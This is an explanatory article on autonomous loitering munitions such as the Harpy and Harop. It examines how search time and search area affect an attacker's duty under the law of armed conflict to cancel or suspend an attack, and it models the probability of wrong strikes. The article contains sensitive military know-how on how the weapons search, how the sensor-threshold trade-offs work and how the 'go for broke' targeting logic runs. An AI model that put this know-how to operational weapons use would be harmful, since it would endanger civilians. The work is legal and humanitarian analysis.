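# Autonomous weapons that search for hours: how mission duration and area affect the ability to cancel or suspend an attack

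## Autonomous weapons and the rules that govern an attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Some autonomous weapons take off before anyone has located a target, then search an area for minutes or hours. For example, an officer might want to destroy two enemy air-defence radars. Reconnaissance from that morning places them somewhere in forty square kilometres of farmland and shows that the farms are empty. The officer judges that a strike on either radar would be lawful and launches a loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that can stay over an area before diving on a target. An hour later, one of the radar crews has driven its vehicle into a village inside the search area, where several hundred displaced people have just arrived. When the crew switches the radar on, the munition detects the signal, matches it to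 a description stored on board, and dives.

Nothing malfunctioned, and the munition hit an enemy radar, as the officer intended. But the launch was judged acceptable because the farms were empty, and by the time of the strike that judgement no longer matched conditions at the site. The law of armed conflict (the treaty and customary rules on conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law) requires an attacker to call off some attacks when the facts turn out to be different from what was expected. Whether the officer had that duty, and could have carried it out, depends on how the weapon works and what the rules require of the people who use it.

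### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most discussion starts from two definitions. One comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets without human intervention. The other comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which uses the term for a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

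Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the directive does not cover them. The directive explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can strike without the operator, so calling a weapon autonomous does not establish whether anyone can stop it.

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard view" in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and find it too broad for many debates, since landmines and missiles that home on radar emissions have satisfied it for decades. Some definitions are much narrower. British doctrine of 2017, for instance, reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which would exclude the radar-hunting munition. The broad definition is more useful here. The officer's difficulty arises because no person picks out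 the particular radar, and it would be the same with far cleverer or far simpler software.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons are still changing. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, found that international forums had no agreed definition. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November, report that a UN expert group has now agreed on one for lethal autonomous weapons, close to the American definition. The American definition dates from January 2023 and may also change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive containing it be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

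An autonomous weapon's sensors measure physical features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, sound or radio emissions. The weapon strikes only when the readings match a stored description called the target profile. For an anti-radar munition, the profile might consist of the frequencies and pulse patterns of certain radar types. A profile describes a kind of object, never an individual one, and usually contains nothing about the surroundings, so a radar in a field and the same radar beside a crowded school can produce an identical match. Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human input to select and strike a target. It can coincide with launch or come later, for example when a munition reaches its search area and an operator switches it from remote control to autonomous mode.

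Weapons that meet the definition are already in service. Warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or from which they have excluded them. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. A munition that roams over farmland for an hour differs from most of these weapons because both it and the people beneath it move, and the operator may not be able to see either.

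### What falls outside the definition

A remotely piloted drone may look much like an autonomous weapon from the ground, but a person watches its video feed and chooses what to hit and when. Many loitering munitions work this way. A single aircraft can have both a piloted and an autonomous mode, so "autonomous" often describes the mode in use rather than the machine.

Missiles that a crew fires at a chosen target are closer to autonomous weapons, because they too may fly and steer themselves without help. The difference is who selects the target. The US directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A weapon sent to destroy the radar at a given grid reference is therefore semi-autonomous,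 while one sent to destroy any radar of a certain type within forty square kilometres is autonomous.

Some homing missiles are borderline cases. They switch on their seekers only in flight, but the directive still treats them as semi-autonomous because crews rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view at that moment. That likelihood presumably falls as the flight gets longer or the seeker's view gets wider, so time and area matter to the classification too.

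The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes an autonomous weapon's part in target selection as the last stage of a longer process. In NATO doctrine, staff officers narrow a pool of candidate targets through rounds of intelligence checks, legal review and ranking, and the attacking unit must then positively identify the object. With an autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target beforehand and the weapon finds a specific object in that category, so no person looks at that object just before force is used against it.

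Advisory software only makes recommendations. The US military's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in drone and satellite imagery, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks intelligence to propose targets. Sari and the ICRC distinguish such tools from autonomous weapons because a person must make at least one decision before any attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That argument has some force where the person does little more than click to approve. But it concerns a different problem, because a person who approves a strike at the last minute can still take account of what has changed.

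### What the law requires of an attacker

The central rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. A strike by an autonomous weapon clearly meets this definition, so each strike must satisfy all the rules on attacks. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins.

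Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that are not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that the user cannot aim at such an objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. In an ICRC example that applies directly to searching weapons, a commander who activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it launches an indiscriminate attack, even if the same weapon would be lawful in an empty desert.

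Article 52 defines a military objective by a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the test depends on current circumstances, an object's status can change. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective during the journey but not afterwards, and a hotel is one while troops sleep in it. A military radar's status is more stable because it is military by nature, which is why the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects of that kind. But destroying a radar that the attacker's own side captured twenty minutes ago offers no military advantage, even though its emissions may not have changed.

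An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), an attacker may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect at the time, so unforeseeable harm does not make the decision unlawful in hindsight. In the opening case, the radar in the village is still a military objective, but the proportionality assessment has changed.

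How far it has shifted depends partly on how military advantage is counted. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that the relevant advantage is that of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts, and the United States agrees. The ICRC accepts a version of this view for the situation described here. If several munitions hunt radars as part of one concerted operation against an air-defence network, the attacker may weigh each strike in light of that operation, provided the operation is a finite event with defined limits. An officer could then justify more risk to civilians around a single radar than its value alone would support, but not unlimited risk.

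Article 57 adds a list of precautions. Several of them fit awkwardly with a weapon whose target nobody has yet found.

| Provision | What it requires | In the radar case |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations | Covers the planning and the hour of searching |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | The officer can check the profile and the area, but not the particular radar |
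| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Weapons and tactics that avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm | The officer must compare the munition with the alternatives, such as one that a person steers |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | No launch if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | The officer must estimate who may be near a radar in an unknown place |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful | Someone must learn about the village and be able to reach the munition |
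| 57(2)(c) | Effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Nobody knows which village to warn |
| 57(3) | Among objectives offering a similar advantage, the one least dangerous to civilians | The munition may dive on whichever radar transmits first |

These duties fall on people. Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC stresses that a machine can carry out technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that determination.

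Much of the list depends on what is "feasible". The Protocol does not define the word, but later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons do, and the ICRC uses their definition: what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The standard therefore varies with the means available. A headquarters with a spare reconnaissance drone can do more to check a village than an infantry company without one.

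It is hard to say whether an attacker can lower the standard by choosing a weapon that cannot be recalled. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon, and that the rules may oblige the attacker to choose the other weapon. On this view, an attacker could not argue that recall was infeasible just because the munition had no radio link, if another weapon would have made recall feasible. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) strongly supports this view because it makes the choice of weapon a precaution in its own right. But it does not settle every case, because military considerations also count. An officer facing heavy jamming could reply that a munition that depends on a radio link would never have reached the radar.

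### Who is bound

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, which binds them in international armed conflicts. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are among the states that are not parties. They are still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states when they follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. The ICRC's study of customary law contains a counterpart to every rule described above, including verification, proportionality and the duty to cancel or suspend. Customary rules on attacks also apply in civil wars and bind armed groups.

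The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. It still accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding law, and Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war and applicable treaties. It does not accept every customary rule as the ICRC states it, and in 2006 senior lawyers at the State and Defense Departments objected to the method behind the ICRC's study. The United States and most of its allies therefore agree on the basic duties, but they may give different weight to the exact wording of a duty such as the one in Article 57(2)(b).

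### Where the difficulty lies

A soldier who aims a rifle judges the target and fires within seconds, so the judgement has little time to become outdated. With a searching weapon, a human judges only once, at or before activation, that the expected strikes will be lawful, and this launch-time judgement has to cover objects that nobody has located. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period, and that they can do so only under strict constraints. Sari doubts that this is enough, because the duty of verification applies to the actual object under attack, and nobody can fully meet that duty before the object is known.

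Conditions change while the weapon searches. Radar crews relocate, civilians flee towards places that were empty in the morning, and control of territory shifts. The longer the search and the larger the area, the more of these changes whoever launches the weapon has to anticipate.

In practice, someone can fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack only if they can find out about the change and stop the weapon. They may be unable to do so because there is no camera over the village, the munition has no receiver, or the enemy has jammed the link.

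## Searching for a target and being fired at one

Conditions can drift much further from what an officer expected when a weapon has to search for its target. A missile fired at a radar the crew has already located arrives there within minutes. A munition that searches for radars may take hours, and nobody can say at launch where it will strike.

A weapon searches independently if it looks through an area for objects that match a target profile and no one chose a particular object before launch. Many weapons that find their own way to a target meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

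### Four weapons compared

An aircrew fires the American HARM (High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile) at an enemy radar they have already identified and decided to destroy. The missile's seeker follows the radar's emissions to correct its aim. As Sari explains, the seeker refines the point of impact but does not choose between possible targets. The HARM therefore does not search independently.

The Israeli Harpy also homes in on radar emissions, but its crew does not need to know where any radar is. The crew sends it to an area, where it circles and attacks a radar whose signal matches one in its stored library. The Harpy meets both conditions, and most of what follows concerns weapons like it.

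Someone who lays a mine also leaves the choice of object open, since they cannot know which vehicle will set it off. But a mine does not search. Sari argues that a typical mine does not even select a target, because it reacts to a stimulus without applying criteria to tell one object from another. The ICRC disagrees and includes mines in its broad definition of autonomous weapons. On either view, a mine can stay dangerous for far longer than any aircraft can fly, but the danger stays where the mine was laid. Separate treaty rules govern mines.

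The SPICE-250, a glide bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, is the hardest of the four to classify. It carries a 75-kilogram warhead up to 100 kilometres and navigates without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored terrain data. In June 2019, Rafael announced that it had tested automatic target recognition on the bomb (Valpolini, 2019, *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*). The software compares the camera's view with three-dimensional models of a type of target, and Rafael says it can distinguish the vehicles of a particular convoy from others nearby. In ordinary use, the pilot picks the type of target and assigns a target to each bomb, so the SPICE-250 closely resembles the HARM.

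The difficulty arises when the bomb cannot find the target the pilot assigned. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), reporters asked a Rafael marketing executive whether it would then choose another. He replied that this "goes into the area of user-defined policies and rules of engagement". The article also describes automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade if enough customers want it. These statements do not quite agree, because the first leaves the matter to the user and the second treats the feature as one Rafael has yet to add. Sari concludes that the operator can move the boundary between human and machine selection. He then analyses, as a thought experiment, a version of the bomb that searches an area for several kinds of target.

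| Weapon | Did a person choose the particular object? | Does the weapon look through an area? | Independent search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | Yes, a radar the crew has identified | No, it flies at that radar | No |
| Harpy | No, only a class of radars | Yes, for hours | Yes |
| Mine | No | No, it waits in place | No |
| SPICE-250 | Yes, in ordinary use | Only on its approach to the target | Only if the user lets it look for other objects |

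The UN expert group's draft rules of June 2026 make much the same distinction. Under the text Sari quotes, a system is not an autonomous weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

### What a Harpy does between launch and strike

*Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, from the trade publication Defense Update, describes the version of the Harpy in service in the mid-2000s. The crew plans the mission at a ground control station and enters waypoints marking the patrol area. Just before launch, they test the seeker against a radar simulator. A rocket booster then pushes the munition out of its canister, and the munition flies to the patrol area on its own.

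Once there, the seeker scans constantly for radar signals along the flight path and to either side of it. When it picks one up, the software compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the munition goes into a nearly vertical dive and follows the signal down. The warhead explodes just above the radar, so that the blast wrecks the antenna and whatever surrounds it, which would include houses in the village from the opening example.

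If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy can break off its dive and go back to circling. Sari, drawing on the manufacturer's account, describes this abort as automatic. It may well save people near the radar, but only by luck, because loss of the signal triggers it and nothing in the sequence detects people or buildings. The mission then continues, so even if the radar crew drives somewhere else, the munition may still be overhead when they start transmitting again. A Harpy that finds no radar destroys itself over an area its operators designated beforehand.

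Much of the Harpy's military value comes from its long wait over an area. A radar crew that suspects one is overhead has good reason to keep its radar off, which makes its air-defence battery much less useful. Defense Update says the weapon threatens enemy radars throughout its mission, and its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises a safe corridor inside enemy airspace. A Harpy battery of three trucks carries up to 54 munitions, enough to launch many at once or to send them in turn to keep an area under threat. Armed forces that shortened the search to protect civilians would therefore give up part of what they bought the weapon to do.

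### Why time and area matter more than software

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS, argue that the main technical difference between the Harpy and the HARM is how long each weapon flies and how much ground it covers. They give the HARM a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, which keeps it in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so even at full speed it can fly for 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long.

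A homing missile that switches on its seeker in flight may recognise only a class of target, as a Harpy does, and relies on a short flight and a narrow view to hit the right one. If a crew fired such a missile without knowing of any target, it would most likely run out of fuel before a suitable one appeared. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that a homing missile is useless unless the person launching it knows the specific target. A loitering munition does not have this practical constraint.

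An early example is the German *Zaunkönig* ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship and aimed at it before firing, because sending the torpedo into the open ocean to search for one would have wasted it. A more recent example is the sensor-fuzed weapon, which releases several small munitions that each home in on a tank. It can hit many vehicles at once, but it flies so briefly that the crew must already know where the group of tanks is.

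If limits on time and area mostly determine whether a weapon is searching for a target or being fired at one, a crew can turn a homing missile into a searching weapon without changing its software. Sari makes this point about missiles that lock on after launch. If the crew widens the release conditions so that the seeker may accept any member of a class of targets within a search area, the missile starts to resemble a Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz therefore advise looking at doctrine and procedures as well as technical specifications. This makes classification harder for outsiders, because armed forces publish far less about their procedures than manufacturers do about their products.

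A long flight does not by itself prevent the attacker from monitoring the target. Some cruise missiles take several hours to reach their targets, and Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the people who launch them may have no up-to-date view of what is there. A building empty at launch may be full by the time the missile arrives. But the attacker knows which building it is and can keep a drone or an observer watching it. With a searching weapon, the attacker would have to watch every place where a matching object might turn up.

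One weakness of the argument is that time and area are matters of degree. Scharre and Horowitz do not say how many minutes or square kilometres separate homing from searching, and a fast munition with 15 minutes of fuel and a wide field of view would fall between their two examples. Their formal definition avoids this problem because it depends, much as the US directive's does, on whether a person chose the specific target. Flight time and area then serve as evidence about that choice, since a crew that fires a weapon practical only against a target already found has very probably found one.

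### What manufacturers offer

Weapons of this kind date back to at least the 1980s, when the United States had a loitering anti-ship missile, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which it withdrew in the 1990s. It also developed Tacit Rainbow to hunt radars and LOCAAS to hunt tanks, but deployed neither. When Scharre and Horowitz surveyed the field in 2015, the Harpy was the only operational munition they could find that loitered and chose its own targets. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, and China had allegedly copied it.

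IAI still markets the Harpy as fully autonomous. Its two-page sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), describes a "fire and forget" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks radars, and mentions "extended loitering capability" without giving a figure. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a product page from another company that markets the weapon, claims missions of up to nine hours. The difference from the 2.7 hours that Scharre and Horowitz calculated probably reflects both a newer version and their method, which gives only a minimum. The descriptions of the Harpy mention no way for a person to recall it.

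The Harop, from the same manufacturer, is a different kind of weapon despite its similar name. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition that can spend up to nine hours searching a designated area for tanks, command posts, supply depots, air-defence systems or uncrewed boats, using a camera and "without prior intelligence". A person supervises the mission remotely and can abort the attack. The Harop can therefore search independently while a human controls the strike, but that control depends on a working radio link. The brochure claims immunity only to jamming of satellite navigation, not of the radio link.

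The smaller Mini Harpy combines the two approaches. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists a 50-kilogram munition with a seven-kilogram warhead, an hour's endurance and a range of 100 kilometres. It has a radar-homing seeker and a camera, and IAI advertises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets of all types. In the same brochure, IAI promises a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage, while its website describes the weapon as both fully autonomous and human-controlled. Which description applies presumably depends on the mode the crew selects.

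| Weapon | Endurance and range | Targets | Can a person intervene in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | At least 2.7 hours and 500 km (Scharre and Horowitz); up to 9 hours (Palladyne AI) | Radars that are transmitting | No means of recall described |
| Harop | 9 hours | Tanks, command posts, depots, air defences, uncrewed boats | Yes, an operator supervises and can abort |
| Mini Harpy | 1 hour, 100 km | Radars, and other fixed or moving targets | Yes, with an operator in control; IAI also offers full autonomy |
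| SPICE-250 | 100 km | Ground targets, including moving vehicles | Yes, until a few seconds before impact |

The Mini Harpy's second seeker also changes what happens when a radar goes silent. Switching off the radar could end an attack by the original Harpy. According to Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025), an operator of the newer weapon can find the silent radar with the camera and continue the attack, so the radar crew loses one means of escape. Civilians nearby may gain some protection, because the operator can see the surroundings and might notice them. If the munition continued by camera without an operator, civilians would lose the accidental protection of the old abort without gaining the protection of an operator's judgment.

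As advertised, most loitering munitions on the market resemble the Harop more than the Harpy. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers say most of them require an operator to authorise each strike and have a two-way link that lets the operator watch the flight and call off the attack. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new treaty rules, links this requirement to uncertainty about when and where the munition will strike and to the many different civilians and objects on the ground. Bode and Watts warn, however, that open sources reveal little about how much control operators actually exercise. An operator may formally approve a target that the software has proposed with little basis for judging it.

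### What is known about use in combat

There is much less evidence of independent search in combat than the sales literature suggests. In its Harpy brochure, IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but names no war, date or target. Its Harop brochure uses the same phrase. Writers on autonomous weapons most often treat the Harpy as the standard example, but Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

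Similar doubts apply to Red Dragon, a newer attack drone from the American company AeroVironment. TWZ's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled* says the drone uses onboard software to recognise targets and makes human control optional. At least one unnamed customer has reportedly used it in combat. Even if true, this does not show that the drone chose its own targets, because the customer may have kept a human in control or sent it to a target that people had already located.

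In the most famous case, a UN Panel of Experts reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made loitering munition, against retreating fighters a year earlier. The panel credited the weapon with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase describes what the munition could do. It does not establish that a Kargu-2 ever found and struck someone whom no operator had picked out, though people often cite the case as the first time an autonomous weapon hunted human beings.

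Sari is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that even if the panel's account is accurate, it does not establish that the munition carried out the whole process of selection on board, including the intelligence checks and formal approval that normally come before a strike. He is right, but independent search requires much less. A munition that looked for anything matching a crude profile of a fighter would qualify even if people had done those checks and given approval beforehand. The Libyan case remains a plausible but unconfirmed report of independent search because there is no evidence about particular strikes, such as a record of the mode in which the crew launched the munition or of whether an operator was watching. If the munition did search independently, that would be more troubling than a search for radars, since a retreating fighter can surrender or be wounded at any moment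 and the law then forbids attacking him.

The difference between locking on and searching is especially easy to miss in Ukraine, because people describe both as artificial intelligence. Suppose a drone pilot sees a tank on the video feed, marks it on the screen and lets software steer the last few hundred metres. The software recognises and follows the tank, but the pilot chose it. This is locking on, which the ICRC explicitly excludes from its definition of an autonomous weapon. If the pilot instead sent the drone over a stretch of road to hit any tank it detected, the drone would be searching, even though the camera and much of the software could be identical.

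Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 models in their catalogue, the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3, a loitering munition that Russia has used in Ukraine. Their research ended in spring 2023, and Russia and Ukraine have since fitted lock-on software to many small attack drones, largely because jamming often cuts the pilot's link shortly before impact. It is difficult to tell from outside whether some of these drones also search for targets that nobody has chosen. Wreckage can reveal a processor and a camera, and video can show a hit, but neither establishes who or what picked the target.

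### Weapons that wait underwater

An encapsulated torpedo mine sits underwater until a passing ship activates it, then releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine, because nobody has chosen the ship and the weapon can pursue it. In 2015, Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2, while the United States had retired its own.

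The PMK-2 only partly fits the definition of independent search. It waits most of the time and moves only after a ship has come close enough to set it off. The area at risk is therefore the torpedo's range around a fixed point, and whoever laid the mine can mark that area on a chart. Scharre and Horowitz add that the undersea environment is less cluttered than land and has less potential for civilian casualties. A busy shipping lane would be an exception. A weapon that waits there for weeks would pose the same problem as one that circles over farmland for hours, because the ships around it keep changing.

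### How armed forces use autonomous weapons now

The Harpy is unusual among autonomous weapons in use today. The ICRC found that humans supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that most operate away from civilians. The clearest examples are defensive systems such as the Phalanx. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems, which include the American Patriot air-defence system and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun.

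These defensive systems have an autonomous mode because an attack may leave a human too little time to approve each shot. The operator may not be able to prevent a first mistaken shot, but can stop the system before it fires again. Operators also work on the same base or vehicle as the weapon, so they can physically disable it if the software fails. A Harpy has a single warhead, so there is no second shot to stop, and its operators cannot physically disable it when it is 200 kilometres away. Long experience with supervised defensive guns is therefore poor evidence that armed forces can control a searching munition equally well.

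The ICRC's account also needs some qualification. For supervised defensive systems, it cites the Scharre and Horowitz survey, which was already ten years old when the ICRC published its paper. The phrase "almost all" cannot include mines, which have no supervisor. The ICRC treats mines as an exception, noting that armed forces have used them with far less restraint and with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. The finding is plausible as a description of how armed forces use their more sophisticated systems, and it fits what Scharre and Horowitz report.

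The ICRC does not expect these habits to last. It points to growing military investment in swarms and in artificial intelligence for targeting, and to a widening range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, including "offensive" ones such as loitering munitions. It warns that these trends could erode the limits armed forces now observe. Bode and Watts believe part of this has already happened. Loitering munitions are mobile, and armed forces appear to have used them against people and a growing variety of objects, sometimes in cities. But in most of the models they studied, an operator is supposed to approve each strike, so their evidence for the spread of loitering munitions is much stronger than their evidence for the spread of weapons that choose their own targets.

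## How the risk of a wrong strike grows with time and area

A longer search takes a weapon past more objects and leaves more time for conditions on the ground to change. Bode and Watts conclude that the growing range and endurance of some loitering munitions appear to have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom these weapons use force. The simple probability calculation below illustrates how such an effect arises and how fast it might grow. Its inputs are round numbers, not measurements of any real weapon.

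A strike can go wrong in two ways. The weapon may mistake something else for a target, such as a lorry for a missile launcher, or it may hit a real target in circumstances the officer did not expect, as with the radar in the village. Better recognition software reduces only the first risk, so the two need separate calculations.

### Mistaken identity

In the early 2000s, the US Air Force was developing small munitions that would search for tanks and missile launchers on their own. Engineers at its Institute of Technology worked out how often these weapons would attack the wrong thing. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, uses the false target attack rate, which is the number of look-alike objects per square kilometre multiplied by the chance that the weapon attacks one it encounters.

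Suppose there is one look-alike for every two square kilometres, and the software wrongly matches 1% of them to the target profile. That gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 false matches per square kilometre, or one per 200 square kilometres. If there are also 0.02 real targets per square kilometre and the software recognises 90% of them, there is about one true match per 56 square kilometres.

The weapon has a single warhead, so its first match ends the flight, whether the match is right or wrong. Let F be the expected number of false matches in the searched area and T the expected number of true ones. If the objects lie scattered at random and each error is independent of the others, the chance that the weapon strikes a wrong object is

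F/(F+T) × (1 − e^−(F+T))

e^−(F+T) is the chance that the weapon finds no match, so the bracket is the chance that it strikes something. The fraction in front of the bracket is the share of matches that are false. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) derive an equivalent formula in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*.

| Area searched | Strikes a wrong object | Strikes a real target | Strikes nothing | Strikes a wrong object if the real targets have left |
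|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km | 4.5% | 16% | 79% | 4.9% |
| 40 sq km | 13% | 47% | 40% | 18% |
| 100 sq km | 20% | 70% | 10% | 39% |

Searching ten times the area multiplies the risk of a wrong strike by only four to five, because the weapon often uses its warhead on a real target first. With these inputs, the risk cannot exceed 22%, however far the weapon flies.

The risk of a wrong strike no longer has that ceiling if the real targets leave. Their departure doubles the risk in a search area of 100 square kilometres, because the weapon keeps searching and only wrong objects remain for it to match. It hardly changes the risk in an area of 10 square kilometres, where the weapon would probably have found nothing anyway. A homing missile has little chance of making the same error because its flight is short.

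A long search without a strike is also evidence that the targets have left. Suppose the officer thought at launch that there was a 20% chance that they had already gone. If the weapon then covers 100 square kilometres and strikes nothing, that chance should rise to about 60%, because a search without a strike is much more likely if the targets are gone. The munitions still in the air late in a mission are therefore disproportionately those with no real target left to hit.

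A weapon that can strike repeatedly has no such ceiling, even when the targets do not move, because a correct strike does not end its search. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) gives the chance that a vehicle with unlimited warheads makes at least one false attack. In the notation above, that chance is 1 − e^−F, which is again 39% over 100 square kilometres.

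### How selective the weapon is

The false-match rate depends as much on the location as on the software. Jacques expects it to be much lower for a missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway junction. He also reports that earlier analyses found this rate to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. An attacker therefore has a military reason to keep it low, because a munition that strikes a tractor by mistake can't be used against a tank.

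A sensor set to accept weaker matches finds more real targets but also more false ones, so the setting that destroys the most targets does not minimize mistaken attacks. In an example from Kish and colleagues with ten look-alikes for every real target, the most effective setting gives a 79% chance of hitting a target and a 16% chance of hitting something else. Capping the chance of a false attack at 10% lowers the chance of hitting a target to 71%.

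They also let the setting vary during the flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the best plan makes the weapon steadily less selective, until near the end it attacks anything it meets. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. The logic is that an unused munition is worth nothing once its fuel runs out, so even a poor match is worth attacking. Under a strict cap, the weapon stays about equally selective throughout. Nothing suggests that any weapon in service works like this, but the result shows how one would behave if its designer aimed only to maximize target hits.

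A smaller search area can also help the attacker. Kish and colleagues assume that the target is probably close to a known point and cap false attacks at 20%. When a weapon with a fixed setting must search a far larger circle, its chance of hitting the target drops from 62% to 6%. The best plan with a variable setting does much better, largely because it switches the sensor off beyond a certain distance, where there are many look-alikes and almost no chance of a target.

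In other cases, no setting meets the commander's requirements. Kish imagines a commander who wants more than a 50% chance of hitting one strategic target and less than a 30% chance of hitting anything else, and calculates that this is impossible in the chosen area, even with five warheads. All these inputs are assumptions. A real commander would need reliable figures for how many look-alikes are in enemy territory, and these may be hard to get.

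### Targets that run away

Mobile targets increase the risk further because the area that might contain them keeps growing. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, describes a hunt for a missile launcher that drives off after firing. A satellite detects the launch, an aircraft relays the position, and another aircraft flies there to release its munitions. Meanwhile, the area that might contain the launcher grows with the square of the elapsed time. A launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within 707 square kilometres after half an hour.

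Naval analysts studied the same problem in hunting submarines. Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, tested a common formula for the chance of finding a fleeing target within a time t after someone last saw it:

1 − e^−(VW/πU²)(1/τ − 1/t)

V is the searcher's speed, W the width of the strip it can examine, U the target's speed and τ the delay before the search begins. As t grows, 1/t approaches zero, so the chance of finding the target levels off below 100%. A searcher that starts too late may never find the target, however long it searches.

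A munition that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and examines a strip one kilometre wide might arrive half an hour after a launcher has left at 20 kilometres an hour. It would have a 13% chance of finding the launcher in half an hour of searching, 21% in two and a half hours, and only 25% with unlimited time. In two and a half hours it would sweep 450 square kilometres. At the false-match rate used above, the expected number of false matches would rise from 0.45 after the first half-hour to 2.25, enough to make a wrong strike more likely than not. The extra two hours would therefore greatly increase the risk of a wrong strike while adding only eight percentage points to the chance of finding the launcher.

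The formula assumes that what happens in one stretch of the search is independent of what happens in the next, which Washburn considers questionable. He tested the formula by having officer-students play pursuer and evader on a screen, and found it "an imperfect but reasonably good approximation". In one of the four set-ups, the pursuers did clearly worse than the formula predicted.

### Facts that go out of date

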